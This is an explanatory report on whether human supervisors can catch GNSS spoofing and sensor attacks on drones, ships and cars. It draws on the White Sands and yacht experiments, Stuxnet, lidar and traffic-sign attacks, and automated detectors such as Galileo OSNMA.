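# Human supervisors as a defence against spoofing of autonomous systems: what operators can and cannot catch

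## What spoofing is and what a human supervisor does

Spoofing means sending counterfeit signals or sensor inputs that a system accepts as genuine. A drone, ship, car or aircraft that steers by such inputs acts on false information about its position or surroundings. Attackers can target cameras and other sensors, but most of the public evidence concerns global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS. Many autonomous vehicles have an operator, a person who supervises one or more of them and can override their decisions. One proposed defence against spoofing relies on the operator to notice when the vehicle's information doesn't match reality and take over. The signs an operator can notice depend first on what happens inside the receiver.

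### How a receiver computes its position

A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts a coded signal that carries the time of transmission and data on the satellite's orbit. The receiver subtracts that time from the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get an apparent distance. One distance places the receiver on a sphere around the satellite, and three spheres narrow its position to a point. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) explains that the receiver also needs a fourth satellite to correct the error of its own clock. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap one, and an error of a millionth of a second puts every distance out by about 300 metres.

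Written out, the measured distance to satellite *i* is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where sᵢ is the position of the satellite, x the position of the receiver, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Since x has three coordinates, there are four unknowns, and four satellites supply the four equations. The solution yields the exact time along with the position, which is why clocks and other equipment on board often draw on the same receiver.

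This calculation does not depend on where the signals came from. If an attacker sends signals whose timings are consistent with one another, the equations give a false position that fits them as well as the true position fits genuine signals. Civil GPS signals have no encryption or authentication that would expose the substitution. Newer signals exist, but Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas observed in March 2026 that many ships still use only the original civilian signal, and that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use any other (Radionavigation Laboratory, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026).

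The genuine signals are also very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation (RIN), describes the usual sequence in conflict zones. Jamming first drowns the true signals in noise. The receiver then searches again for anything that resembles a satellite and locks on to the counterfeits, which are stronger than the noise. A more refined attack aligns counterfeit signals with the genuine ones, then raises the power of the counterfeits until the receiver follows them, with no break in reception. An operator gets a warning from the cruder attack, because it leaves a gap in which the receiver has no position.

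### What an operator would notice unaided

Jamming alone only deprives a system of its position. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the effects of jamming as typically immediate and noticeable to the crew, whereas those of spoofing may be harder to detect and slower to appear. EASA therefore rates spoofing as the greater safety risk. The electrical engineer Kassas makes the same distinction in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, writing that spoofed equipment appears to crews and automated systems to be working normally.

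Jamming can also be hard for operators to recognise. Cockpits have no alert that separates it from spoofing, and EASA notes that crews can mistake the side effects of one for those of the other. Crews may not suspect interference at first, because a technical fault in their own aircraft can look similar (Franklin, 2026, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*). In a RIN survey of mariners, summarised in Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf*, 20% of respondents lacked confidence that their systems could easily detect jamming, compared with 27% for spoofing. That gap is barely wider than the survey's six-point margin of error, and the survey recorded opinions about equipment rather than measurements of its performance.

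Spoofing is easier to notice when the false position is far from the true one. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Telegraph, mentions an aircraft over Poland whose spoofed position was in Lima, Peru. Any crew would immediately reject that position, but most false positions are close to the true one. A slow-drift attack is the hardest to see because it shifts the reported position in steps small enough to pass for ordinary error.

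Meaconing, in which an attacker picks up genuine satellite signals and rebroadcasts them, is easy to confuse with spoofing. The signals' content is authentic and only their timing is wrong, so encryption alone does not prevent the attack. A receiver that locks on to them computes the position of the antenna that first picked them up. If that antenna is fixed, a moving vehicle will seem to have jumped somewhere else and stopped there, which an attentive operator could well notice. The operator has much less to notice if the attacker picks up the signals near the vehicle.

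Hijacking the command link means attacking the radio channel through which the operator gives orders. The vehicle's navigation still gives its correct position, but the instructions it receives are false. If the channel that returns position and video still works, the operator would see the vehicle ignore commands or carry out ones that nobody at the control station had sent. A spoofed vehicle shows neither sign, because it still follows the operator's commands and the display shows it on course.

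### The White Sands test of 2012

A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys gave the first public demonstration of spoofing on a civilian drone in June 2012. The group's own account, WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), traces the idea to December 2011, when the United States lost a spy drone over Iran and an Iranian engineer said that he and others had captured it by GPS spoofing. Humphreys doubted this because the drone probably had access to encrypted military signals. Commercial drones had no such protection, and Congress had just told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to prepare to open American airspace to them by 2015. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to a trial at White Sands Missile Range on condition that the team bring all the people and equipment, including the target drone.

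The spoofed drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter of a type that police forces used. Its navigation system used an extended Kalman filter to combine readings from a civil GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors into one running estimate.

The drone's ground station ordered it to hover 50 feet up. From a hilltop about half a mile away, the team broadcast counterfeit signals that matched the genuine ones at the drone's antenna, then quickly raised the power until the receiver followed the counterfeits. They then made the drone's computed position drift upwards, and the autopilot lowered the drone to correct for a climb that had not happened. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground.

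In the earliest public case of drone spoofing, a human pilot rescued the drone, but the case is only weak evidence for human supervision as a defence. The test involved one vehicle, hovering low, and the pilot was part of an exercise designed to mislead that vehicle. It shows that manual control can defeat a spoofer once somebody uses it, but not how often an operator without warning would take over. The drone also carried an altimeter that did not depend on GPS, yet the autopilot still flew it towards the ground.

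### How common interference is

Most of the current figures come from crewed ships and aircraft. An expert from Satellite Applications Catapult told a British parliamentary hearing in November 2026 that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that the maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 GPS jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, affecting 124,235 different vessels.

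RIN's survey, published in January 2026, is the most detailed account of interference from ships' bridges. Of 271 respondents, 212 had experienced interference, nearly four in five. Among those who had sailed in the Persian Gulf, the share was over 80%, and more than half of the encounters there lasted for many hours or longer than a day. These rates can't be applied to mariners in general, because RIN invited responses from "anyone in the maritime sector who has experienced GNSS interference", as quoted by GPS World, so people who had experienced it were the most likely to answer. The sample size is also not entirely clear, since the institute's announcement, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), mentions more than 100 sector experts and 300 captains.

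The airline association IATA (2026) found that reports of GPS spoofing nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, rising by 193%, while reports of jamming rose by 67%. The rise has not been steady everywhere. Latvia's air navigation service logged 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, but only 848 in the first ten months of 2026, about 28% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). OBOZ.UA, citing The Telegraph, reports that the number of flights spoofed on 1 August rose from 27 in 2023 to 1,394, fell to 806, then rose to 1,444 in 2026.

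Many of these totals depend on somebody noticing the interference and reporting it. When interference affected about fifty aircraft over the Netherlands for some twenty minutes on 9 November 2026, air traffic control confirmed reports from seven that were bound for Schiphol, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Other crews may have reported elsewhere, but the two numbers clearly measure different things. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 post from the audit office of Congress, finds that the FAA lacks the tools to detect spoofing as it occurs and can investigate only after receiving a report. Spoofing is harder to notice than jamming, so figures based on reports probably understate it more.

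EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. It also says that technical solutions for every aircraft type are impossible in the short term, so it proposes operational measures in the meantime. In practice, this puts much of the burden on pilots and controllers.

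### Supervisory control

The person responsible for an autonomous vehicle usually has supervisory control, which means that the machine steers while the human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, the plan of a drone training study, distinguishes this from manual control. Under manual control, the participant flies the drone with two joysticks, one for altitude and heading and the other for movement forwards and sideways. Under supervisory control, the participant places waypoints on a map and the drone flies between them by itself. Airline crews on autopilot and ship's officers following an automatic track work in much the same way, so experiments with pilots and seafarers are relevant to drones as well.

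Such arrangements differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the operator must approve each action, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop", the vehicle stops and waits for approval. If the operator only monitors and may intervene, which is called having a human "on the loop", the vehicle carries on until someone overrides it. Monitoring allows one person to supervise several vehicles, but an attack the operator misses continues uninterrupted.

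Requiring approval guarantees that someone looks before the vehicle lands or changes route, but it adds less protection against spoofing than it seems to. The operator judges what the vehicle proposes, and the proposal is usually sensible if the vehicle's reported position is correct. Flying on to the next waypoint, for example, would then be the right decision. Much of the harm also comes from actions that need no approval. The drone at White Sands descended because its autopilot was correcting its height, and supervisory control is designed so that humans don't have to approve such corrections.

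In both arrangements the operator needs independent evidence, meaning information about the vehicle's true state that the attacker has not falsified. A map that plots the vehicle at its GNSS position does not provide this. A pilot can look out of the window, but a remote operator depends on what the vehicle sends back, which may include a camera image, or on an outside source such as a radar track. Other instruments may also be affected because they use GNSS data. In the RIN survey, 70% of respondents reported effects on the electronic chart and 51% on the radar, and RNT Foundation reproduces the institute's complaint that radars, radios and speed logs take in GNSS data that many of them do not need for their main function. ADMIRALTY (2025), the British chart publisher, advises crews to use older methods: dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point using speed, heading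 and time, and plotting by hand when close to shore. It also urges extreme caution with the positions that other ships broadcast, since the same attack has probably corrupted those too.

### Four outcomes of one judgement

The operator has to decide whether the vehicle is under attack, even without good evidence. They may correctly identify an attack, correctly rule one out, miss an attack, or raise a false alarm.

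| | Operator reports an attack | Operator reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle is under attack** | Hit | Miss |
| **Vehicle is not under attack** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarise an operator's performance. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of attacks, and the false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without an attack. Judging an operator requires both. Suppose an attacker spoofs 10 vehicles in a fleet of 100. An operator who reports an attack on every vehicle has a perfect hit rate but raises 90 false alarms. One who never reports an attack raises no false alarms and is right about 90% of the vehicles, but misses all 10 attacks.

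The same table applies to a detector, the software or hardware that raises an alarm when it classifies a signal as false, so people and machines can be compared directly. A miss leaves the vehicle acting on the attacker's signals, while a false alarm may take a vehicle off its mission unnecessarily or lead an operator to abandon a working navigation system. The table does not show how quickly an attack was recognised. If the safety pilot at White Sands had recognised the attack a few seconds later, it would still have counted as a hit, even though the drone would have crashed.

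## The argument for keeping a human supervisor, premise by premise

The case for a human supervisor starts from the limits of automated detection. A drone's software can compare its sensors with one another and reject a position that jumps. But Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* that a slow-drift attack can escape such checks if the attacker controls enough sensors. The Duke University team argued that people probably do better than automation when uncertainty is this high, because they can supply context the system lacks. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) reported the same experiments more fully in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* and concluded that joint detection by operators and automation is viable.

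Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Detectors miss some attacks.
2. The operator has independent evidence of where the vehicle is or what surrounds it.
3. The operator can compare that evidence with the state the vehicle reports, and can tell a match from a mismatch.
4. The operator will make the comparison, either unprompted or when asked.
5. An override then takes effect before the vehicle comes to harm.

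If all five hold, an operator will stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed.

### What would refute each premise

All five premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. The claim that detectors miss attacks is the easiest to establish, because a single miss is enough. Bhatti and Humphreys report one in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, where a detector they designed for ships missed the slow stage of an attack they carried out themselves. Refuting the claim would require a detector that catches every attack, including those designed to evade it, without more false alarms than crews will tolerate.

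Whether the operator has independent evidence is partly an engineering question. For a given vehicle and attack, an engineer can trace each item on the operator's screen to its source and strike out whatever the attacker controls. The premise fails if nothing is left, or if what is left would look the same with or without an attack, so that P(E | attack) = P(E | no attack) for any remaining observation E.

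An experiment can test the comparison directly by showing people matching and mismatching evidence and scoring their answers. If their hit rate is no higher than their false alarm rate, they are guessing, which would refute the premise. The Duke participants were wrong in roughly 15 to 20% of their checks, so they were not guessing.

The premise that operators will make the comparison fails if they have the evidence and the skill but don't look. Operators who check a vehicle only when a detector raises an alarm will never examine the attacks that the detector missed, and those attacks were the reason for wanting an operator. They can still reject false alarms, but that is a different defence. To catch missed attacks, operators must check unprompted or respond to a prompt other than an alarm. Elfar and colleagues chose scheduled prompts. Their software plans the drone's route and when to prompt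 the operator to confirm the drone's position, whether or not anything seems wrong.

The last premise fails when the vehicle would come to harm before the operator could recognise the attack and take control. It also fails if the operator's commands no longer reach the vehicle.

The argument needs all of these steps to succeed in the same incident. Among the attacks that detectors miss, the share that an operator stops is

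P(evidence) × P(check | evidence) × P(recognise | check) × P(in time | recognise)

If each of the four probabilities were, for illustration, 0.9, their product would be about 0.66, and about a third of those attacks would still succeed. Good performance at one step is therefore little evidence that the whole defence works. The first step is having independent evidence, without which even an alert and skilful operator has nothing to compare.

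### A separate signal and a separate interpretation

One way an operator can get independent evidence is through a separate signal that the attacker has not falsified. In the Duke simulator, for example, the map plots each drone at its reported GPS position, while the camera shows the ground beneath its true position. If the map shows a motorway junction and the camera shows fields, one of them is wrong.

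A person provides a separate interpretation by reading the same data as the vehicle's software. For example, stickers on a stop sign might lead a car's software to classify it as a speed limit sign. The camera has still recorded the scene accurately, so a remote operator who looks at the image can probably see a stop sign with stickers on it.

The two kinds protect against different attacks. A second reader helps little against a false signal, because a person looking at a map of spoofed GPS positions has the same wrong information as the autopilot. A second reader may be enough against the stickers, because the image still contains the correct information.

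The need for a separate signal justifies adding another sensor, but not necessarily a human, because software could compare the two sensors. In Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, the signal-processing consultant Logan Scott recommends automatic checks for agreement between sensors with "uncorrelated vulnerabilities", such as inertial sensors, atomic clocks and eLoran, a radio navigation system with transmitters on the ground. The case for a human supervisor therefore depends on people interpreting the evidence better than software does, or at least making their mistakes on different occasions.

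### The yacht experiment of 2013

A year after the White Sands test, Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas spoofed a crewed ship. The researchers were aboard by invitation as the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, sailed from Monaco to Rhodes in June 2013. According to the university's Cockrell School of Engineering, the experiment took place about 30 miles off the Italian coast. The team's transmitter on the upper deck gradually overpowered the genuine signals at the ship's two GPS antennas, and no alarm sounded.

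The false signals made the yacht appear to drift slowly sideways, as it would in an ocean current. The captain had to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned route, so he steered back towards it. Each correction took the real ship off course while the display showed it returning to the route. By the end, the crew's own steering had put the yacht on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one.

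Humphreys said that everyone aboard the yacht could feel it turn, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line". The wake was also visibly curved. The spoofer could not falsify this evidence, but it did little to expose the attack because it was about as likely without one. The crew had ordered the turns, and a ship correcting for a real current also turns and leaves a curved wake.

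The same problem affects dead reckoning. A navigator who compares it with GPS is working with this relation:

GPS position − dead-reckoned position = drift from wind and current + attacker's offset

The navigator knows the left side of the equation but not how much each term on the right contributes. An independent measurement of the current would separate the two. But crews usually estimate the current by comparing dead reckoning with GPS, as Bhatti and Humphreys explain. They therefore count the attacker's offset as water movement.

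Bhatti and Humphreys list other instruments that a crew could check GPS against, including radar, the echo sounder and weather sensors. Radar is the most promising, because echoes from a coastline or a buoy should match the chart. Its range for this purpose is about 20 kilometres at best, and the yacht was well beyond that. Even close to land, the match is often poor because of tides, coarse charts and ordinary measurement errors, so many crews either don't make the comparison or wouldn't trust it.

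Such evidence is more useful when the ship can tolerate a larger error. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the risk from the worst plausible attack for a detector that combined GPS with compass and speed readings and raised about one false alarm a month. The chance of the ship going 400 metres off course undetected was above 90%, but the chance of it going 7 kilometres off undetected was close to zero. Dead reckoning can therefore protect a ship in mid-ocean fairly well, but not one approaching a harbour between underwater rocks.

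The experiment involved one crew on one voyage, so it can't provide a detection rate. The yacht's speed log was also broken, which removed one of the usual checks, although a log that measures speed through the water would not have revealed a false current. The crew had the advantage of knowing that the test was coming, but The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the course changes were still too subtle for them to detect out of sight of land.

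An older accident shows the opposite failure, in which the crew had good evidence but disregarded it. In June 1995 the cruise liner *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. No attacker was involved. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off its track. Near Nantucket the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another, and they still trusted the displayed position when a lookout sighted blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground minutes later. A missing buoy is much more likely when a ship is in the wrong place, so the independent evidence was sufficient to catch the error.

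### Stuxnet and falsified displays

The yacht's attackers falsified only the GPS signals. Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, falsified what the plant's monitoring systems reported. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that the malware reprogrammed industrial controllers and was built to hide the changes from the equipment's operator. Natanz's control-room staff worked by supervisory control, as the human supervisors of autonomous vehicles do.

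Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, distinguishes two attacks that popular accounts often merge. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Before the attack began, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop to the plant's legitimate control program, which passed them on to the control-room screens and any software alarms. Neither a person watching the screens nor a software alarm would have detected anything wrong, because both relied on the same recording.

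The later attack changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors and involved no replay. The malware suspended the legitimate program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have shown a constant number, as operators expected, since rotor speed doesn't vary in normal operation. Langner could not establish whether Natanz had such a screen. His account rests on the code and on knowledge of the plant, so it is good evidence of what the attackers designed but not of how the operators behaved. He also notes that outsiders don't know how many controllers the malware infected.

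The rotor attack left one signal untouched, the sound of the centrifuges. It slowed at least 164 of them from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 120 and then ran them up again, and Langner thinks that experienced staff in the hall would have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. Remote operators seldom have such evidence. An operator ashore, for example, would not have felt the *White Rose of Drachs* turn. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a study of interfaces for the remote operation of autonomous vehicles, reports that remote operators lose sounds, the feel of the pedals, and an accurate sense of speed, acceleration and gradient.

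For a drone, the equivalent of Stuxnet would be an attack on the camera feed. The Duke experiments assume that this feed is genuine. If it is not, the operator loses the separate signal the check depends on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on remotely controlled walking robots, treats inserting false content into an operator's display as part of a distinct class of threats that compromise the human controller. The survey proposes that a robot should gradually take over from an operator who is no longer fit to control it, but that an attacker must not be able to trigger this transfer to remove the human.

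Operators may be able to detect a replayed recording, because it does not respond to commands. If an operator turns the camera left and the picture doesn't move, something is wrong with the picture or the link. This check would not expose an attacker who generates false images in response to each command, but that attack is much harder than replaying 21 seconds of data.

### A drone over open sea or above cloud

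An operator cannot always work out a drone's position from its camera feed, even when the feed is genuine. In 641 attempts at Duke to judge whether a drone was where the map placed it, 36 participants compared road patterns in 59.3% of cases, terrain in 23.7% and landmarks in 17.0%. The camera shows none of these when the drone is far out at sea or above an unbroken layer of cloud.

Elfar and colleagues built a model that suggests how the check would fail. They showed people 100 pairs of map locations, asked how similar each pair looked, and trained software to predict the answers. In the model, the probability of a correct answer equals people's tendency to see the two places as alike when the places are the same, and one minus that tendency when they differ.

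Two patches of open water look almost identical, so under this model an operator would nearly always judge that the camera matches the map. The operator would raise almost no false alarms, but would also miss almost every case in which the drone was off course. The team did not run its experiment over open sea or cloud, so this result is an inference from the model. If it is correct, the check is worse than useless there, because the operator would confidently report that all is well.

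Planners can partly avoid the problem by choosing where the checks take place. The Duke software selects routes over ground where the drone's reported position would be hard to confuse with anywhere an attacker could have diverted it to. In the team's simulated mission, the software could guarantee some chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attacker only if the drone had more than four checks. The guaranteed accuracy of a check also fell the longer the drone flew without one, presumably because the attacker could have taken it to more places by then, some of which resembled the reported position.

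On a long sea crossing, there may be no landmark the operator can use to check the vehicle's reported position. The operator would then need another independent signal, such as a radar track from a ship or shore station.

### Altered signs and false lidar returns on the road

A supervisor's separate interpretation should help most with road vehicles, since many attacks on them exploit how software classifies images. In an early example, Robust Physical Perturbations, researchers altered a stop sign so that software recognised it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) lists it among the classic attacks on sign recognition, alongside later ones that use projected light, laser beams and shadows.

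More recent work has moved from laboratory software to cars on sale. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test on vehicles from two leading brands, driven ten times past each altered sign on a sunny afternoon. The attack counted as successful if the car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign, depending on the scenario. The overall success rate was 97%.

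That figure measures how often the cars were wrong. The argument also depends on a remote operator being right in those cases, which the figure doesn't show. Conditions also vary between tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tested adversarial patches along the edges of signs printed on A4 paper, which were much smaller than real ones. People would probably read many altered signs correctly, particularly those with visible stickers or projections. But an attacker could put up a convincing counterfeit of a genuine sign, and then the operator and the software would make the same mistake.

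In attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, the data themselves are false. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser returns to shift a ground vehicle's estimate of its own position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. The attack worked against all three popular lidar-based positioning methods tested. A remote operator looking at the lidar map would see the false position, but a car in the wrong lane should be obvious on an ordinary camera, which provides a separate signal.

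Cameras are not always separate in this sense. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used plain mirrors to make objects appear in or disappear from a car's lidar data, which was enough to trigger hazardous driving in a self-driving software system. Mirrors also reflect visible light, so the camera image would contain a misleading reflection too. A person might recognise the mirror, but the protection would then come from the person's interpretation and not from the second sensor.

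Most autonomous cars already combine several sensors, so a car may act on false information from one sensor while another has the correct information. *SoK* (2025), a review of how attacks lead to crashes, finds that several lidar attacks succeed only if lidar dominates when the software combines sensor data. An operator who trusts the camera over the lidar could correct that error. But attackers can also target several sensors at once. In a different review with the same short title, *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that used an infrared laser against the camera and false returns against the lidar, producing phantom objects that the car's software accepted with high confidence. A remote operator would see the same falsified camera image. Khan and colleagues also found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked one sensor in isolation and that real-world testing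 was limited, so it is hard to say how often a camera would remain trustworthy in a serious attack.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows that a person can misread a scene even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record that the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. A single incident can't show how often agents make such mistakes, but in this one the car had correctly stopped and moved off because of the human's answer.

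## How automated spoofing detectors work and what they miss

The argument for a human supervisor starts from the premise that detectors miss some attacks. Many receivers have little protection. At a conference in Portland in 2017, somebody failed to shut down a satellite signal simulator properly, and many phones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time, according to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026). Every September, Norwegian authorities transmit hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks on the island of Andøya so that companies and institutions can test their equipment. These attacks constantly fool simple receivers, according to the European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*.

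Better-protected receivers have a detector that measures something an attacker finds hard to imitate. Some detectors examine the radio signal, while others compare the computed position with information from other sources. The attacks a detector misses depend largely on which method it uses.

### Signal power and quality

Genuine GPS signals are weaker than the thermal noise at the antenna, so the total power in the band is normally almost constant. Most receivers have an automatic gain control, an amplifier that keeps the incoming signal at a suitable level for digitizing. When a nearby transmitter adds power, the amplifier reduces its gain, and a detector can use that drop to trigger an alarm.

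Borowski, Isoz and colleagues, in *Detecting False Signals with Automatic Gain Control*, tested gain monitoring at a range in northern Sweden. They set the alarm at two standard deviations below the normal gain and drove a car towards a hilltop repeater that was rebroadcasting genuine GPS signals. One receiver lost its position after about 138 seconds and 30 seconds later began reporting the position of the repeater's source antenna. Its gain had fallen below the alarm level well before it lost its position.

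Monitoring the gain costs almost nothing because most receivers already have the amplifier. However, the gain varies with the air temperature around the antenna, and Argo and colleagues warn that readings from Android phones depend on the device in ways that manufacturers do not fully disclose. A drop in gain also does not distinguish spoofing from jamming. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* reports that a 2025 method based on calibrated received power can distinguish them, but only once the receiver has locked on to the false signal.

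A check on signal power is most likely to miss counterfeits that are only slightly stronger than the genuine signals. Ordinary variation in power would also set off any alarm sensitive enough to catch them. Borowski and colleagues expected careful calibration to expose even sophisticated spoofers, but tested only a simple repeater.

Signal-quality checks look for distortion in the received signal. To measure a signal's arrival time, the receiver compares it with its own copy of the satellite's code, shifted slightly earlier and later. With a single clean signal, the match weakens evenly on either side of the best fit. A counterfeit that overlaps the genuine signal makes this pattern uneven. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) notes that such checks can work against attacks that distort the signal. If the attacker jams the genuine signals first, the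 receiver may lock on to a counterfeit that shows no distortion because no genuine signal overlaps it.

These checks need little extra hardware, but they need measurements from inside the receiver, which ordinary phones do not provide. Reflections from buildings also distort genuine signals. Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) explain in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* that normal variation of this kind often leads to false alarms or missed attacks.

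### Direction of arrival with several antennas

Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, but a lone spoofer transmits all its counterfeits from one place. A receiver with two antennas can detect this. If the antennas are a distance d apart, a wave arriving at angle θ to the line between them travels d cos θ farther to one than to the other. The resulting difference in phase is

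Δφ = 2πd cos θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength, about 19 centimetres for the main civilian GPS signal. Satellites in different parts of the sky generally produce different values of Δφ. If every signal produces the same value, they probably all come from one transmitter.

This method can catch a slow-drift attack from its first second, because it doesn't depend on how plausible the false position is or how closely the attacker matches the power of the genuine signals. It needs extra antennas, specialised hardware and more computation, which is a particular burden on small drones and cheap cars. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a less expensive alternative that needs no additional hardware. It compares signal strengths as the antenna points in different directions, since counterfeits from one transmitter should strengthen and weaken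 together.

An attacker with several well-separated transmitters could imitate the spread of genuine signals and defeat both versions. Coordinating them would be much harder than using one, so measuring direction still protects against many attackers.

### Cryptographic authentication

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, lets civilian receivers check that its navigation data are genuine. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025. A receiver carries out the check in these steps:

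1. It stores the navigation data that a satellite broadcasts.
2. It stores a tag, a short code that Galileo has computed from the data with a secret key.
3. It receives the key, which Galileo publishes only after the tag.
4. It confirms that the key belongs to Galileo, computes the tag for itself and compares the two.

An attacker who alters the data cannot compute the right tag until the key is released, after which anyone can. The receiver must therefore know that the data and tag arrived before the key's release, which normally requires a clock accurate to within 30 seconds. The receiver can't simply set that clock from the signals it is testing. If it doesn't have the correct time, it can get it from an external clock or a secure internet time service (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix*).

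Authentication also takes time. A Galileo receiver typically computes its first position within 30 to 60 seconds, but with the software available to Galan and colleagues, the first authenticated position took about 100 seconds on average. Their improvements cut this to 68.8 seconds under an open sky. After the first authenticated position, the service is designed to supply newly authenticated data every 30 seconds.

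Galileo's OSNMA service authenticates the data a satellite broadcasts but not the signal's arrival time, so it cannot rule out meaconing, in which an attacker rebroadcasts genuine signals. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) confirms that the service does not authenticate the distance measurement. The document also restricts OSNMA to purposes that do not affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems supplement it, so an autonomous car or passenger aircraft could not rely on it alone.

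A failed authentication check does not prove spoofing. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes real jamming that researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded in eastern Estonia. Their receiver continued to track satellites, but authentication failed for some of them even though nobody was spoofing the signals. A receiver that treated every such failure as spoofing would raise false alarms whenever jamming was strong enough to disrupt authentication.

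Adoption has begun with road freight. Since December 2025, the EU has required every newly registered truck and bus to have a smart tachograph (a device that records driving) with OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says future versions of OSNMA will also authenticate GPS navigation data. It acknowledges that the service cannot prevent spoofing and only helps a receiver identify inauthentic data.

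A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, is intended to authenticate the distance measurement by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure arrival times. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed positions from it. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), the signal remained reliable during live spoofing at Andøya. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

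Galileo's Signal Authentication Service will make it much harder to generate a false signal, but it will not rule out meaconing, in which an attacker rebroadcasts genuine signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that users will download code sequences encrypted with future OSNMA keys. A receiver can therefore check a signal only after Galileo has published the matching key.

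### Inertial sensors and the residual test

Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation, and counterfeit satellite signals do not affect the sensors themselves. Software can add up these measurements from a known starting point to predict where the vehicle should be. Most autonomous vehicles already carry inertial sensors, so the extra cost is mainly software. However, the sensors' errors accumulate, so the navigation system keeps using GPS to correct the prediction.

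The usual check compares each GPS position z with the predicted position ẑ. The difference is the residual:

r = z − ẑ

A residual of five metres is alarming if the prediction is normally accurate to one metre, but not if it is accurate to ten. The detector therefore scales the residual by S, its expected covariance, which describes how large the ordinary errors are in each direction and how they vary together. It raises an alarm when

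r′S⁻¹r > h

where r′ is the transpose of r and h is the threshold. If the errors east–west and north–south are independent and each has a standard deviation of three metres, the left side is simply the squared length of the residual divided by nine.

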